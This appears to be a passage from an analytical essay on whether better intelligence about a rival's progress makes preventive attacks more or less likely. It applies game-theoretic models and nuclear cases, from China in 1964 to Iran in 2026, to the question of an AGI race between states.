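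Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2024), in *Deterrence games and the disruption of information*, consider an attacker that does not know whether its enemy can jam its intelligence. A state that can jam gains from it, so each state has a reason to acquire the ability. But the more likely the attacker thinks jamming is, the more readily it strikes, and everyone can end up worse off, including states that cannot jam. With the payoffs of the bomb builder's game and 95% accuracy, their formulas give about 14 attacks per 100 targets if one target in five can turn the attacker's signal into noise, compared with 9 if none can. The number of targets that build a bomb rises from 6 to 20, because those that can jam always build.

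Both games assume that an innocent target wants to avoid an attack. *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) adds a "provocateur", a regime that would welcome an attack while it has nothing to hide, because an unjustified strike would win it support at home and abroad. The provocateur builds no bomb and refuses inspection. If the attacker thinks that a state refusing inspection is more likely to be an ordinary regime with a bomb than a provocateur, it may strike even after its intelligence service correctly reports "no bomb". This can happen whenever the intelligence is less than perfect, so good intelligence no longer reassures as it did in the original game.

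The results also depend on what the attacker fears. Jelnov and colleagues contrast their work with a model by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, in which an opportunistic attacker wants to strike only if the weaker state does *not* have the weapon, because a state that has it could hit back. In that model, the weaker state can deter attack by leaving its enemy unsure whether it has the weapon, and it has less need to build one. If a rival's AI would be dangerous to attack once it existed, uncertainty about whether it already existed might restrain an attacker in the same way. A clear report that the rival was still a year away would then remove that restraint.

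### A programme that advances in stages

A model in which the bomb builder chooses once and its enemy gets one report leaves out that real programmes take years and that foreign intelligence services learn about them gradually. In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, a state with good intelligence can wait until the last moment to attack. The state knows it has a competitor but not how far that competitor has got. The model also assumes that the competitor will keep trying, so good intelligence cannot deter the competitor.

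Bas and Coe argue that a rival could not calm its enemy just by reporting slow progress. Every state in this position would report the same, so its enemy would ignore the message. Inspectors can check the claim, so a state that really is making slow progress may let them in to head off an attack, while one close to success has strong reason to delay them. A rival's willingness to admit inspectors may therefore be evidence of slow progress, although in the bomb builder's game innocent states often refuse them too.

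In Bas and Coe's 2016 model, by contrast, the rival decides whether to invest in a programme at all. They find that better monitoring may encourage the rival to invest, whereas in Debs and Monteiro's theory it discourages investment. Policies that delay the programme may also encourage the rival to invest. A likely reason is that a state confident of noticing the final steps has no need to strike early, which makes it safer for the rival to begin. The rival could then work for years under observation, hoping either to complete the final steps unnoticed or to trade the programme for concessions.

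Bas and Coe's finding conflicts with that of Jelnov and colleagues less than it seems to. In Jelnov and colleagues' game, a state can attack as soon as it discovers a rival's programme, so a rival that expects to be discovered usually gives up. In Bas and Coe's, a state that discovers an early-stage programme only watches it more closely. Monitoring deters a rival from starting a programme only if the rival expects to be punished for starting. If the threat is to act only at the last moment, the rival can work for several years at little risk.

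### Can a government give up an AI lead?

The most reassuring result from these models of nuclear programmes is that good intelligence prevents attacks, because a target that expects its enemy to see it can decide not to build. Debs and Monteiro's theory and Jelnov and colleagues' game both reach this result, but it may not hold for AI. The option of inviting inspectors matters much less, since the main conclusions of Jelnov and colleagues' game still hold when Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser leave it out.

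A secret state project to build AGI would fit the theory fairly well, because a government would choose whether to launch it, assign researchers to it and supply it with an unusual number of chips. If the government expected its rivals to notice the project and respond with sabotage or an attack, it might well decide that the project was not worth the risk. Accurate intelligence would then make both the project and the attack less likely.

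Debs and Monteiro's peaceful result does not cover a lead that grows out of ordinary commerce, because such a lead resembles the economic growth they set apart from military investment. Suppose dozens of companies in one country improve their models to sell them to businesses, and the improvements add up to a military advantage that nobody planned. The rival then has no single decision to detect or to deter with a threat. The leading country's government could stop the growth only by holding back a large part of its own economy, which it might lack the legal power or political support to do.

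Bas and Coe treat the spread of a weapon as beyond two states' control if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks and neither state can monitor the other well enough to enforce an agreement to forgo it. A technology that offers both prosperity and military power easily meets the first condition. The second is harder to judge, because it depends on what outsiders can learn about training inside a data centre that also serves ordinary customers. If both conditions hold, better information lets a government see what is coming but gives its rival no reason to change course.

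The bomb builder's game can show how much this matters. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 targets in 100 cannot stop and the other 80 can. With perfect intelligence, the 80 never build and the attacker leaves them alone, but it strikes all of the other 20, whereas in the original game it struck none. At 95% accuracy, it strikes 19 of the 20 and mistakenly strikes 4 of the 80, for a total of 23 attacks, compared with 9 in the original game. Improving the intelligence further prevents the 4 mistaken attacks but does not protect the states that cannot stop.

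Many governments would fall between these extremes, because they could stop building but would give up a lot by doing so. In the game, the less the target values peace without the weapon, the more accurate intelligence must be before it has a calming effect. A government that regarded advanced AI as the basis of its future prosperity might keep building even if it expected its rivals to catch it nine times in ten.

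A government would find it even harder to stop its AI projects if its rival had projects of its own. In these nuclear games, the attacker is already the stronger side and asks the weaker one to remain weak, whereas both sides may be building in an AI race. A government that stopped under threat would become the declining state, with the commitment problem its rival had just escaped, because the rival would have promised nothing about its own research. Few governments would accept that unless the rival also stopped or gave a guarantee it could not easily take back.

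A rival might also doubt that its enemies would judge its capabilities and intentions correctly. Foreign intelligence services might notice a very large data centre and still misjudge what its models can do, or whether the government means to use them for war. The rival might wrongly think its enemies were badly informed, in which case, as Ma and Biran's result implies, their good intelligence would not restrain it. The rival also could not easily prove that its intentions were peaceful. An inspector can look for a bomb, but the same chips can run a customer service model one month and train a military one the next. Letting foreigners examine the software closely enough to tell the difference might also reveal the trade secrets that gave the country its lead.

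Better information does not solve the commitment problem when a rival cannot stop. Jelnov and colleagues cite Moon and Souva's study of territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, which found that reducing uncertainty about each other's resolve may not make escalation less likely when states cannot make credible promises. *Peaceful Uncertainty* suggests that uncertainty may even help prevent war. In its model, states estimate future power shifts from past and present capabilities, whereas most theories assume that states foresee them. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than those theories predict. A precise forecast of a lead that nobody could halt might therefore remove one reason for holding back.

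Detecting a choice and forecasting a trend can thus have opposite effects, even if equally accurate. A government that knows its rivals will detect a secret AGI project has a reason not to start one. But a government facing a forecast that its companies will pull far ahead within three years has nothing specific to give up. The difference narrows if a decisive lead would require a separate, visible step, such as an enormous training run or handing AI research over to AI systems. The government might be able to promise not to take that step and leave its companies free to do everything else. If the lead could come from many small improvements instead, promising to give up any one of them would do little to reassure a rival.

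## What did states do when they expected a rival to get nuclear weapons?

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* finds that states have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941, and have seriously considered doing so at other times. For some of these cases, documents and memoirs now let us compare what leaders expected with what happened, which nobody can yet do for AI.

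### China, 1960–1964

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, American intelligence knew little about China's nuclear programme beyond its existence. Mao Zedong had ordered a full-scale effort in 1955, and Chinese officials hid the plants behind code names. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be intolerable.

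Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct what analysts told President Kennedy about China's nuclear program and what his government considered doing about it. The analysts changed the expected date of China's first nuclear test in almost every estimate.

| Date of estimate | When analysts expected the first test | How sure they were |
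|---|---|---|
| December 1960 | Most probably 1963 | Called their evidence "fragmentary" |
| April 1962 | Early 1963 at the soonest, but probably after 1963, perhaps by several years | Had found no sign of a plutonium plant |
| July 1963 | Early 1964 at the soonest; later in 1964 or in 1965 if normal difficulties arose | Disclaimed any very high confidence; an undiscovered reactor could allow a test at any time |
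| August 1964 | After the end of 1964 | Thought China lacked the material for a test in the next few months |

China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964, so the July 1963 estimate was accurate, but partly by luck. The analysts assumed China would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had for their first bombs. They mistook a nuclear fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor, apparently because it looked like a French one. They also thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was less than half the size it needed to be, but it was months away from producing enough uranium for a weapon.

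The analysts made the same mistake in their last estimate, although they had better evidence. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a tower at a test site that would be ready within two months. The analysts still put the test in 1965 or later, because they thought the supposed reactor at Baotou could not produce enough plutonium any sooner. They had also seen agents' reports that the test would definitely come in 1964, but nobody in Washington treated these as decisive. According to one report, Premier Zhou Enlai had told the leader of Mali to expect the test in October.

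Kennedy's officials considered many ways to stop China's nuclear programme. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, listed options that ran from propaganda through sabotage and blockade to a tactical nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called overt force unrealistic because China might break any promise extracted from it. Kennedy hoped for Soviet help. In July his envoy Averell Harriman raised the subject in Moscow, but Nikita Khrushchev wasn't interested and predicted that a nuclear China would become more restrained. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men to a place as distant as Baotou would be shot down.

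Despite all this activity, nobody had carefully studied what a Chinese bomb would change until Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, wrote a report of more than 200 pages. He shortened it for wider circulation in October 1963. Johnson concluded that the bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia for the indefinite future, because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States. He expected Beijing to want its bomb mainly to deter an attack, and he worried more about the political effect on China's neighbours. The study recommended keeping existing policy, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). Bundy's aide Robert Komer told him that if Johnson was right, the United States had less incentive to attack.

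In April 1964 Johnson finished a second study, on the attack itself. An attack would have had advantages, such as removing India's most immediate reason to build a bomb. But American intelligence might not have found all the important plants, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. A successful attack would delay China's nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years, and Beijing would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences.

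Bundy remained attracted to using force, but President Lyndon Johnson, who had succeeded Kennedy in November 1963, faced an election and still had no Soviet support for it. In mid-September 1964 he and his senior advisers decided to let China test a nuclear weapon rather than attack it without provocation. Two weeks later Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that a test might come soon. By then the government had predicted the date roughly correctly, and it did nothing to stop the test.

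Better knowledge could have pushed the decision on whether to attack China's nuclear programme either way. Kennedy was already looking for ways to attack. If analysts had told him in July 1963 that China would test a bomb in fifteen months, using uranium from Lanzhou, he would have had a deadline and the right target. Better knowledge of the consequences of a Chinese bomb encouraged restraint, though The Diplomat's title overstates the influence of Robert Johnson's work. Burr and Richelson found no proof that the president ever saw the second study, and the lack of Soviet support and the coming election also favoured restraint. But Robert Johnson's forecast held up well. China did not use its bomb as cover for a major war, and Richard Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test. Robert Johnson's worry about China's neighbours was also justified, as India tested a nuclear device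 in 1974.

### Osirak, 1981

Israel faced a similar decision about Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin was convinced that Saddam Hussein wanted it to make bombs, and Israeli estimates suggested that Iraq might have one by the mid-1980s. The heads of Mossad and military intelligence opposed a raid, but Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on June 7, 1981, killing 11 people by Jelnov and colleagues' count.

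Israel attacked when it did because it expected the Osirak reactor to start operating soon, even though it estimated that an Iraqi bomb was still several years away. The government said that the reactor would start in July or September, and that bombing it after that could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Begin also faced an election in three weeks that he might lose, and he doubted that his opponent would attack.

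Begin was right that Saddam was interested in nuclear weapons, but it is much less clear that Osirak would have produced one. French technicians were to work at the site, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, were to visit it. Iraq would have found it difficult to make enough plutonium for a bomb without either group noticing.

After the raid, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium, and its staff grew from a few hundred to several thousand over the decade. Richard Betts and Dan Reiter, both cited in Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom*, doubt that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Defenders of the raid answer that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that it would also have had a plutonium route if Osirak had survived. Neither side can know how hard Saddam would have tried to build a bomb if Israel had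 not bombed the reactor.

The raid also made Iraq's programme harder to detect. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the Gulf War began in January 1991. After the war, inspectors found more than twenty sites, and it was the inspectors, not the bombers, who dismantled most of the programme.

Israel might have been more patient in 1981 if Begin had known that Osirak was a slow and heavily watched route to a bomb, because he would have had less reason to treat the reactor's start as the last chance to act. But he had said that Israel would not allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction, and certainty about Saddam's ambitions would have strengthened that resolve. A few years later, full knowledge of Iraq's secret programme could have given Israel a stronger reason to attack than anything Begin knew about Osirak.

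### Iraq, 2003

The discovery of that programme embarrassed Western intelligence services. Because they had missed a large effort once, their analysts were reluctant ten years later to conclude from a lack of evidence that Iraq had stopped.

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies told Congress with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, and with moderate confidence that it would have a nuclear weapon between 2007 and 2009. A key piece of evidence was Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew most about the equipment, thought they were for rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau did not find the case for a revived nuclear programme compelling. Leaders who read only the main judgement could easily miss how much the agencies disagreed.

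The forecast was wrong. The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it. The invasion was therefore a mistaken attack. It overthrew Saddam's government, and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the war and the fighting that followed.

Saddam could have done more to prove that he had no weapons of mass destruction. According to Jelnov and colleagues, many people in Iraq's ruling circle believed that he had them. He thought that admitting he had none would weaken him at home and in the Arab world, and might encourage Iran or Israel to attack. He also never expected foreign troops to reach the heart of Iraq. He therefore let inspectors in without cooperating fully, so that they could never quite clear him. This behaviour fits well with Debs and Monteiro's game-theoretic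 explanation of the war as a product of poor intelligence.

On March 7, 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Some American officials did not trust the inspectors, and some wanted to remove Saddam whatever they found. Proof that Iraq had no programme would still have made the war harder to start, because the administration's case to Congress and its allies relied heavily on the threat of nuclear weapons. Of the five cases, this is the clearest one where accurate knowledge would have made an attack less likely, provided that the leaders believed it.

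### Syria, 2007

Early in 2007 Israeli agents obtained photographs taken inside a large, windowless building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. The photographs showed a nearly complete reactor of a North Korean design. The building had no power lines to suggest it was for generating electricity, and Syria had not declared the reactor to the IAEA.

Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. The CIA had high confidence that the building was a reactor but only low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, since nobody had found a plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel. Bush recalled telling Olmert that he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies were willing to call it a weapons programme. The intelligence failure in Iraq had led him to demand stronger evidence. He suggested exposing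 the reactor and pressing Syria to dismantle it, but Olmert did not want to wait.

Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on September 6, 2007. Israel said nothing publicly for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. Syria denied that there had been a reactor and cleared the site, but the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor. No evidence has emerged that Syria tried to rebuild it. The raid looks better in hindsight because the jihadist group Islamic State took over much of the surrounding region in 2014, which nobody could have predicted at the time of the raid.

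In this case, accurate knowledge made an attack more likely. Without the photographs, Israel would have had only a suspicious building, and it might have waited until the reactor was running, when bombing it would have been more dangerous. But Israel and the United States saw much the same evidence and made different decisions. Israel was closer to Syria and would accept less risk. The Americans demanded proof that Syria had everything it needed to make a weapon, and that proof would probably have come only after the safest time to attack had passed.

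### Iran, from Stuxnet to the war of 2026

Foreign intelligence services and inspectors have watched Iran's nuclear programme for more than twenty years, and in 2007 better information about its current state made an American strike less likely. That November, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped designing a weapon in 2003, though it was still learning to enrich uranium. President Bush later wrote that he could hardly bomb a country for a weapons programme that his own agencies thought it had suspended.

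Sabotage seemed to be a less risky way to delay Iran's nuclear program than a military attack. Researchers and journalists attribute the computer worm Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted to it. In 2009 and 2010, the worm probably destroyed about a thousand of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Estimates of the delay range from a few months to two years. Iran replaced the machines and was soon enriching more uranium than before.

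In 2015, Iran agreed to limit its enrichment of uranium and accept closer inspection. American officials estimated that the agreement lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018. Iran later broke the limits, and began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021.

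Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when Israel attacked on June 13, 2025, according to Murphy (2026), in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, a Reuters report. Uranium at 60% is a short step from the roughly 90% needed for weapons, and by an IAEA yardstick Iran had enough for ten weapons if it enriched the stock further. Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, and the US director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon.

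These statements are compatible because Iran could be very close to having the material for a bomb without having decided to build one. Everyone knew roughly how much uranium Iran had, because inspectors still had access to its declared sites. They disagreed about what its leaders would do next, and measuring the uranium more precisely could not settle that. Iran also could not easily promise that it would never take the last step, so good information about its capabilities did not solve the commitment problem.

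Israel also had reasons to attack that had little to do with a new forecast. In 2024 its forces had badly weakened Iran's air defences and Iran's ally Hezbollah, which made an attack less risky than it had been for years. A government may therefore attack because the risk has fallen, even if its estimate of the threat has hardly changed.

The United States joined Israel's 12-day campaign against Iran, which destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence estimated that the campaign had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, but the Pentagon soon estimated one to two years. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, eight months after the first campaign.

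Tehran responded to the second attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz, an important route for the world's oil. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) says a June memorandum ended the war, but this is hard to reconcile with later events. In October, Murphy still described a seven-month war that US Vice President JD Vance wanted to end. *US War on Iran, Day 259* (Lucas, 2026) reports that American forces carried out "minor" strikes in November on Qeshm Island, in the strait. On December 4, *Scoop* (Ravid, 2026) reported that the two countries had no plans for direct talks. Iran wanted the United States to lift its sanctions and naval blockade first, and Trump had said he would not decide what to do next before the new year.

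The attacks have not removed the uranium that was supposed to justify them. Iran may still have enough of it, enriched to 60%, for up to ten bombs, according to experts in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Trump said in November that he would "do it again", because in the long term it was "the only answer". Vance blamed the war for the Republican losses in that month's elections. A preventive attack can thus hurt leaders politically well before anyone knows whether it worked.

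The strikes have also made Iran's programme much harder to observe. By June 2026 the IAEA had no information about Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency is especially worried about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen. Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked. The Arms Control Association adds that the agency has noticed regular traffic at the entrance to nearby tunnels, where it believes Iran keeps its enriched uranium. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the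 programme, according to Open Magazine's *US-Iran Talks Continue as JD Vance Pushes for a New Ceasefire*.

The attack on Iran made intelligence about its nuclear programme less accurate, whereas in the bomb builder's game the accuracy of the attacker's intelligence is fixed. Inspectors could count Iran's stockpile before the first round of strikes, but a government considering another round now has to guess its size. If it guesses wrong, it may attack a programme that Iran has abandoned or miss a bomb.

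The Iranian case also fits Bas and Coe's theory of nuclear programmes better than the hope that observation alone will deter such programmes. Iran's rivals discovered its enrichment programme in 2002 and followed it closely, yet it continued for more than twenty years. For most of that time they threatened to attack only if Iran came close to a weapon, so Iran could build up its capabilities step by step without provoking a large attack. Observation did not prevent such an attack once Iran seemed close to a weapon.

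### What larger samples add

Five cases chosen because they are famous could easily be unrepresentative. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They then examined how the pairs of states involved differed from other pairs.

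In Fuhrmann and Kreps' model, a history of violent conflict between two states made an attack, or serious consideration of one, much more likely (coefficient 2.845, standard error 1.006). Fox and colleagues re-ran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same result. In a logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, a coefficient of that size would multiply the odds by about 17. The 95% range would be very wide, from about 2 to more than 120, because there are so few attacks to learn from. Attacks remain rare even between enemies. For example, if the chance in a given year were 1 in 10,000 without a violent history, it would be about 1 in 600 with one.

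In an earlier summary of the work, Fuhrmann and Kreps also challenge the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation stops states from attacking. They find that states will accept serious consequences if they see a particular country's bomb as a serious threat. American documents on China repeatedly mention both fears, but they can be consistent with this finding. Robert Johnson first argued that a Chinese bomb would not be very dangerous, and only then that the consequences of an attack would be too serious to justify it. If Kennedy's view of the threat had prevailed, the same consequences might have looked acceptable.

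The study does not compare governments that had accurate intelligence with those that had poor intelligence, so it offers more evidence about which rivals states fear than about the quality of their forecasts. A state may attack an old enemy because it has learned something about the enemy's programme, or because it assumes the worst from every ambiguous sign.

Bell and Johnson (2015) address forecasts more directly in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*. They point out that a test of preventive war theory needs to measure how leaders expect their power to change, while most data record only the power states already have. They therefore built a statistical model to predict each state's future power, and used it to estimate the state's chance of winning a later war. When one state's expected chance of winning rose, the other became more likely to start a war against it.

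This result supports the claim that expected power shifts can cause wars, and it covers conflicts in general, not only those over nuclear weapons. But the expectations come from a model, and real leaders may have expected something else. In 2002, for example, American leaders expected an Iraqi bomb that a model with accurate data would not have predicted. The result also concerns the size of the expected shift, so it doesn't show whether leaders who were more certain of a given shift were more likely to attack. A sharper forecast would change how certain leaders are.

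Forecasters have often been wrong about how far nuclear weapons would spread. In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Arms Control Wonk's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) notes that experts repeatedly predicted "cascades", in which one country's bomb would lead many others to build their own, but the spread was limited and slow. Forecasts about individual countries erred in both directions, so a government could not have corrected them by assuming that its analysts always exaggerated. American analysts expected the Soviet bomb later than it came, missed most of Iraq's programme in the 1980s, and then wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had one.

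Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, identify five serious problems in research on the spread of nuclear weapons. One is that it is hard to say, even in hindsight, when a nuclear programme began or ended. China's could begin with Mao's decision in 1955, or with the research institutes and plants of 1958. Researchers rarely check whether their findings hold with different dates, so a statistical result about states that were "close" to a bomb can depend on a judgement that another researcher would have made differently. Another problem is that researchers overlook influences such as prestige and bureaucratic power.

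### Missing cases and a missing yardstick

A list of attacks on nuclear programmes will make good intelligence look more dangerous than it is if it leaves out the attacks that intelligence made unnecessary, and most of those cases are missing from the record. A government that expects its enemies to find and bomb a nuclear programme may decide not to start one, which leaves nothing to detect or attack. The decision may also go undocumented, since few leaders like to admit that a threat worked. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, and some American officials credited the example. But Libya had been negotiating for years to escape sanctions, so nobody can say how much the fear of attack contributed.

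The record also includes few attackers. Israel or the United States made the decision in all five cases, and none of the targets had nuclear weapons of its own at the time. American leaders hesitated to attack China in 1964 even though it could retaliate only against Taiwan and American bases in the region.

The greatest difficulty in applying this history to AI may be that a bomb is much easier to define than a decisive lead. A nuclear test is unmistakable, and the IAEA can express Iran's distance from a weapon in kilograms of uranium. Even so, governments disagreed about whether to act when a rival had a reactor, when it had a stock of enriched uranium, or only when it decided to build a weapon. Two competent analysts could disagree about whether the same AI system was AGI, especially under a definition as broad as Burdette and Demelash's. Even if they agreed, they would still have to work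 out how the system affected the balance of power. Robert Johnson needed more than 200 pages to answer that question about China's bomb, even though Hiroshima had shown eighteen years earlier what such a weapon could do.

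## How strong is the motive to attack in an AI race?

When Robert Johnson studied the Chinese bomb, he asked how much it would change and what an attack would achieve. Burdette and Demelash ask similar questions about AGI. They consider whether continued rapid progress would tempt governments to use force, without taking a position on whether AGI is technically close. They call the probability of war low, but that is imprecise, and even a 2% chance of war between two nuclear powers would justify a great deal of effort to reduce it.

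### When the pressure to attack is greatest

In a report that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash expect the pressure for preventive action to depend on how leaders judge four things: what kind of power shift is coming, how well each way of stopping it would work, the drawbacks of each, and whether conflict with the rival is inevitable. "Conflict" here includes excessive demands from a stronger rival as well as war.

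A forecast of a rival's AI progress mostly affects beliefs about the power shift. The beliefs that raise the danger of attack most are that AGI will bring decisive and lasting military advantages, that it will bring explosive economic growth, and that change will be fast. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, the danger falls, because a state that is behind can hope to catch up.

The other variables could matter just as much. The United States would be unlikely to bomb British data centres however close Britain came to AGI, because few Americans expect a conflict with Britain. An attack might also achieve little, since researchers would keep what they had learned and copies of a model might survive elsewhere. Robert Johnson thought an attack on China's nuclear plants would gain four or five years. Attacking data centres could gain much less time if the country had many of them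 and the industry to build more.

In the abstract of their earlier working paper, Burdette and Demelash compare the likelihood of preventive *wars* in different situations. In the abstract of the published report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they compare preventive *attacks*, though they still describe the probability of war as low. The change matters because an attack need not lead to war. Syria did not retaliate when Israel bombed its reactor in 2007, and Stuxnet did not start a war with Iran. Sabotage or a single air strike could therefore be much more likely than war.

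From three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The variables they use suggest some reasons. A state that already has AGI knows that it works and has some idea of what it can do, while a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly has only a forecast. If AGI has improved its weapons, the leading state can also expect its attack to work better and provoke less damaging retaliation. If the state that is behind attacked, it might give a reason for revenge to a rival that could soon be much stronger.

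The historical evidence for this finding is limited. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it, though it might have acted differently if it had known how soon the monopoly would end. Both of the events being compared are also unlikely, so even the more likely one may never happen.

If the finding is right, though, a forecast that a rival will catch up may be more dangerous than a forecast that it is about to take the lead. A government that already has AGI could be alarmed to learn that its rival is six months from catching up. A rival that is behind might therefore want to hide its progress most carefully just before it draws level.

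### What leaders believe about AGI

Karl Mueller argues, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that peace depends less on the actual speed of progress towards AGI and its real consequences than on what leaders believe about them. He lists four advantages that enthusiasts expect AGI to give a state: weapons others cannot defend against, defences that make it invulnerable, explosive growth, and the means to manipulate an enemy's political system. A leader who expects all four has a strong motive to attack a rival that is close to AGI, even if AGI would in fact provide none of them.

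Suppose two leaders read the same intelligence report, which gives a rival an 80% chance of building AGI within the year, but they disagree about AGI's effects. The sceptic has the same doubts as in the opening example, and so sees only a 12% chance that the rival will gain a decisive lead. The believer is 90% sure that AGI would bring a very large advantage and 90% sure that the advantage would last, and so sees a 65% chance. Suppose also that a rival's decisive lead would do each leader 100 units of harm, and that an attack certain to prevent it would do the attacker 40. The believer attacks because the expected harm from not attacking is 65 units, while the sceptic puts it at only 12 and does not attack.

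The sceptic would not attack even if certain that the rival would build AGI within the year. The same certainty would raise the believer's figure to 81%, but the believer would not attack if the service put the rival's chance of success below about 49%. A better technical forecast can therefore matter a great deal to a leader who already expects AGI to be decisive, and it can push that leader towards or away from attacking.

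If the risk of nuclear war raises the expected cost of attacking from 40 to 70, the believer holds back when the rival's chance of success is 65%. The believer attacks only if that chance is above about 86%, which requires a very confident forecast. If the cost rises above 81, no forecast of the date is enough to make the believer attack.

Clark thinks the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders become "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is close and will transform the world. He sees a dilemma in whether to inform them, because doing so could turn sceptics into believers. Most people would say that keeping leaders uninformed is crazy. Clark doesn't recommend it, but he doesn't think that objection settles the question.

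Official silence about AGI probably wouldn't work, because leaders can hear about it from many other people. Mueller advises the United States not to oversell AGI's military potential while it leads the race and its rival is insecure. But he admits that the US government has relatively little influence over how AGI is described, because AI companies and their supporters have strong incentives to make large claims that attract investment. Officials who said nothing would leave those claims unanswered. They could instead explain both what AGI might do and the reasons to doubt that it would be decisive, although this is harder than only warning or only reassuring.

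According to the abstract in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language notice of a RAND paper, uncertainty about AGI's consequences might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how near the danger is. The four variables help explain the difference. A leader who thinks the worst outcome would be the end of the state may act on a small chance of it, particularly if that leader expects an attack to bring few losses, while one who thinks the worst outcome is a few bad years of trade will probably wait.

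Desperate leaders have taken very large risks before. Mueller cites Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 and thinks China's leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected to lose the race to AGI decisively. But they might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private American company. If so, they would have less to fear from the company's success than many Americans assume.

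### How quickly would AGI become power?

The believer in the illustration could be wrong about what AGI would do for a rival. CNAS describes five ways AGI could affect the balance of power between the United States and China. It could increase economic growth, give one state more influence over the world's information, and provide new military capabilities. It could also escape human control on a large scale or have later political effects. The last two might leave the state that built AGI weaker than before. Even the benefits depend on whether AGI can do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives.

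James Fearon, who developed the theory of the commitment problem, goes further in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that getting AGI first would not let a state conquer a well-armed nuclear power or force it to concede its most important interests. He uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence, so his argument does not assume that AI will stop improving.

Fearon notes that until nuclear weapons existed, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear power can threaten an enemy's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The United States has thousands more warheads and a far larger economy, yet it has not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons. Fearon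 concludes that even enormous growth from AGI would not give a state a meaningful military advantage of this kind over a nuclear-armed rival.

Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side can throw the weaker one even if it cares less about winning. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can then win without being stronger. War is still possible, and Fearon thinks the risk grows with how much both sides care about the issue in dispute, as they might about Taiwan.

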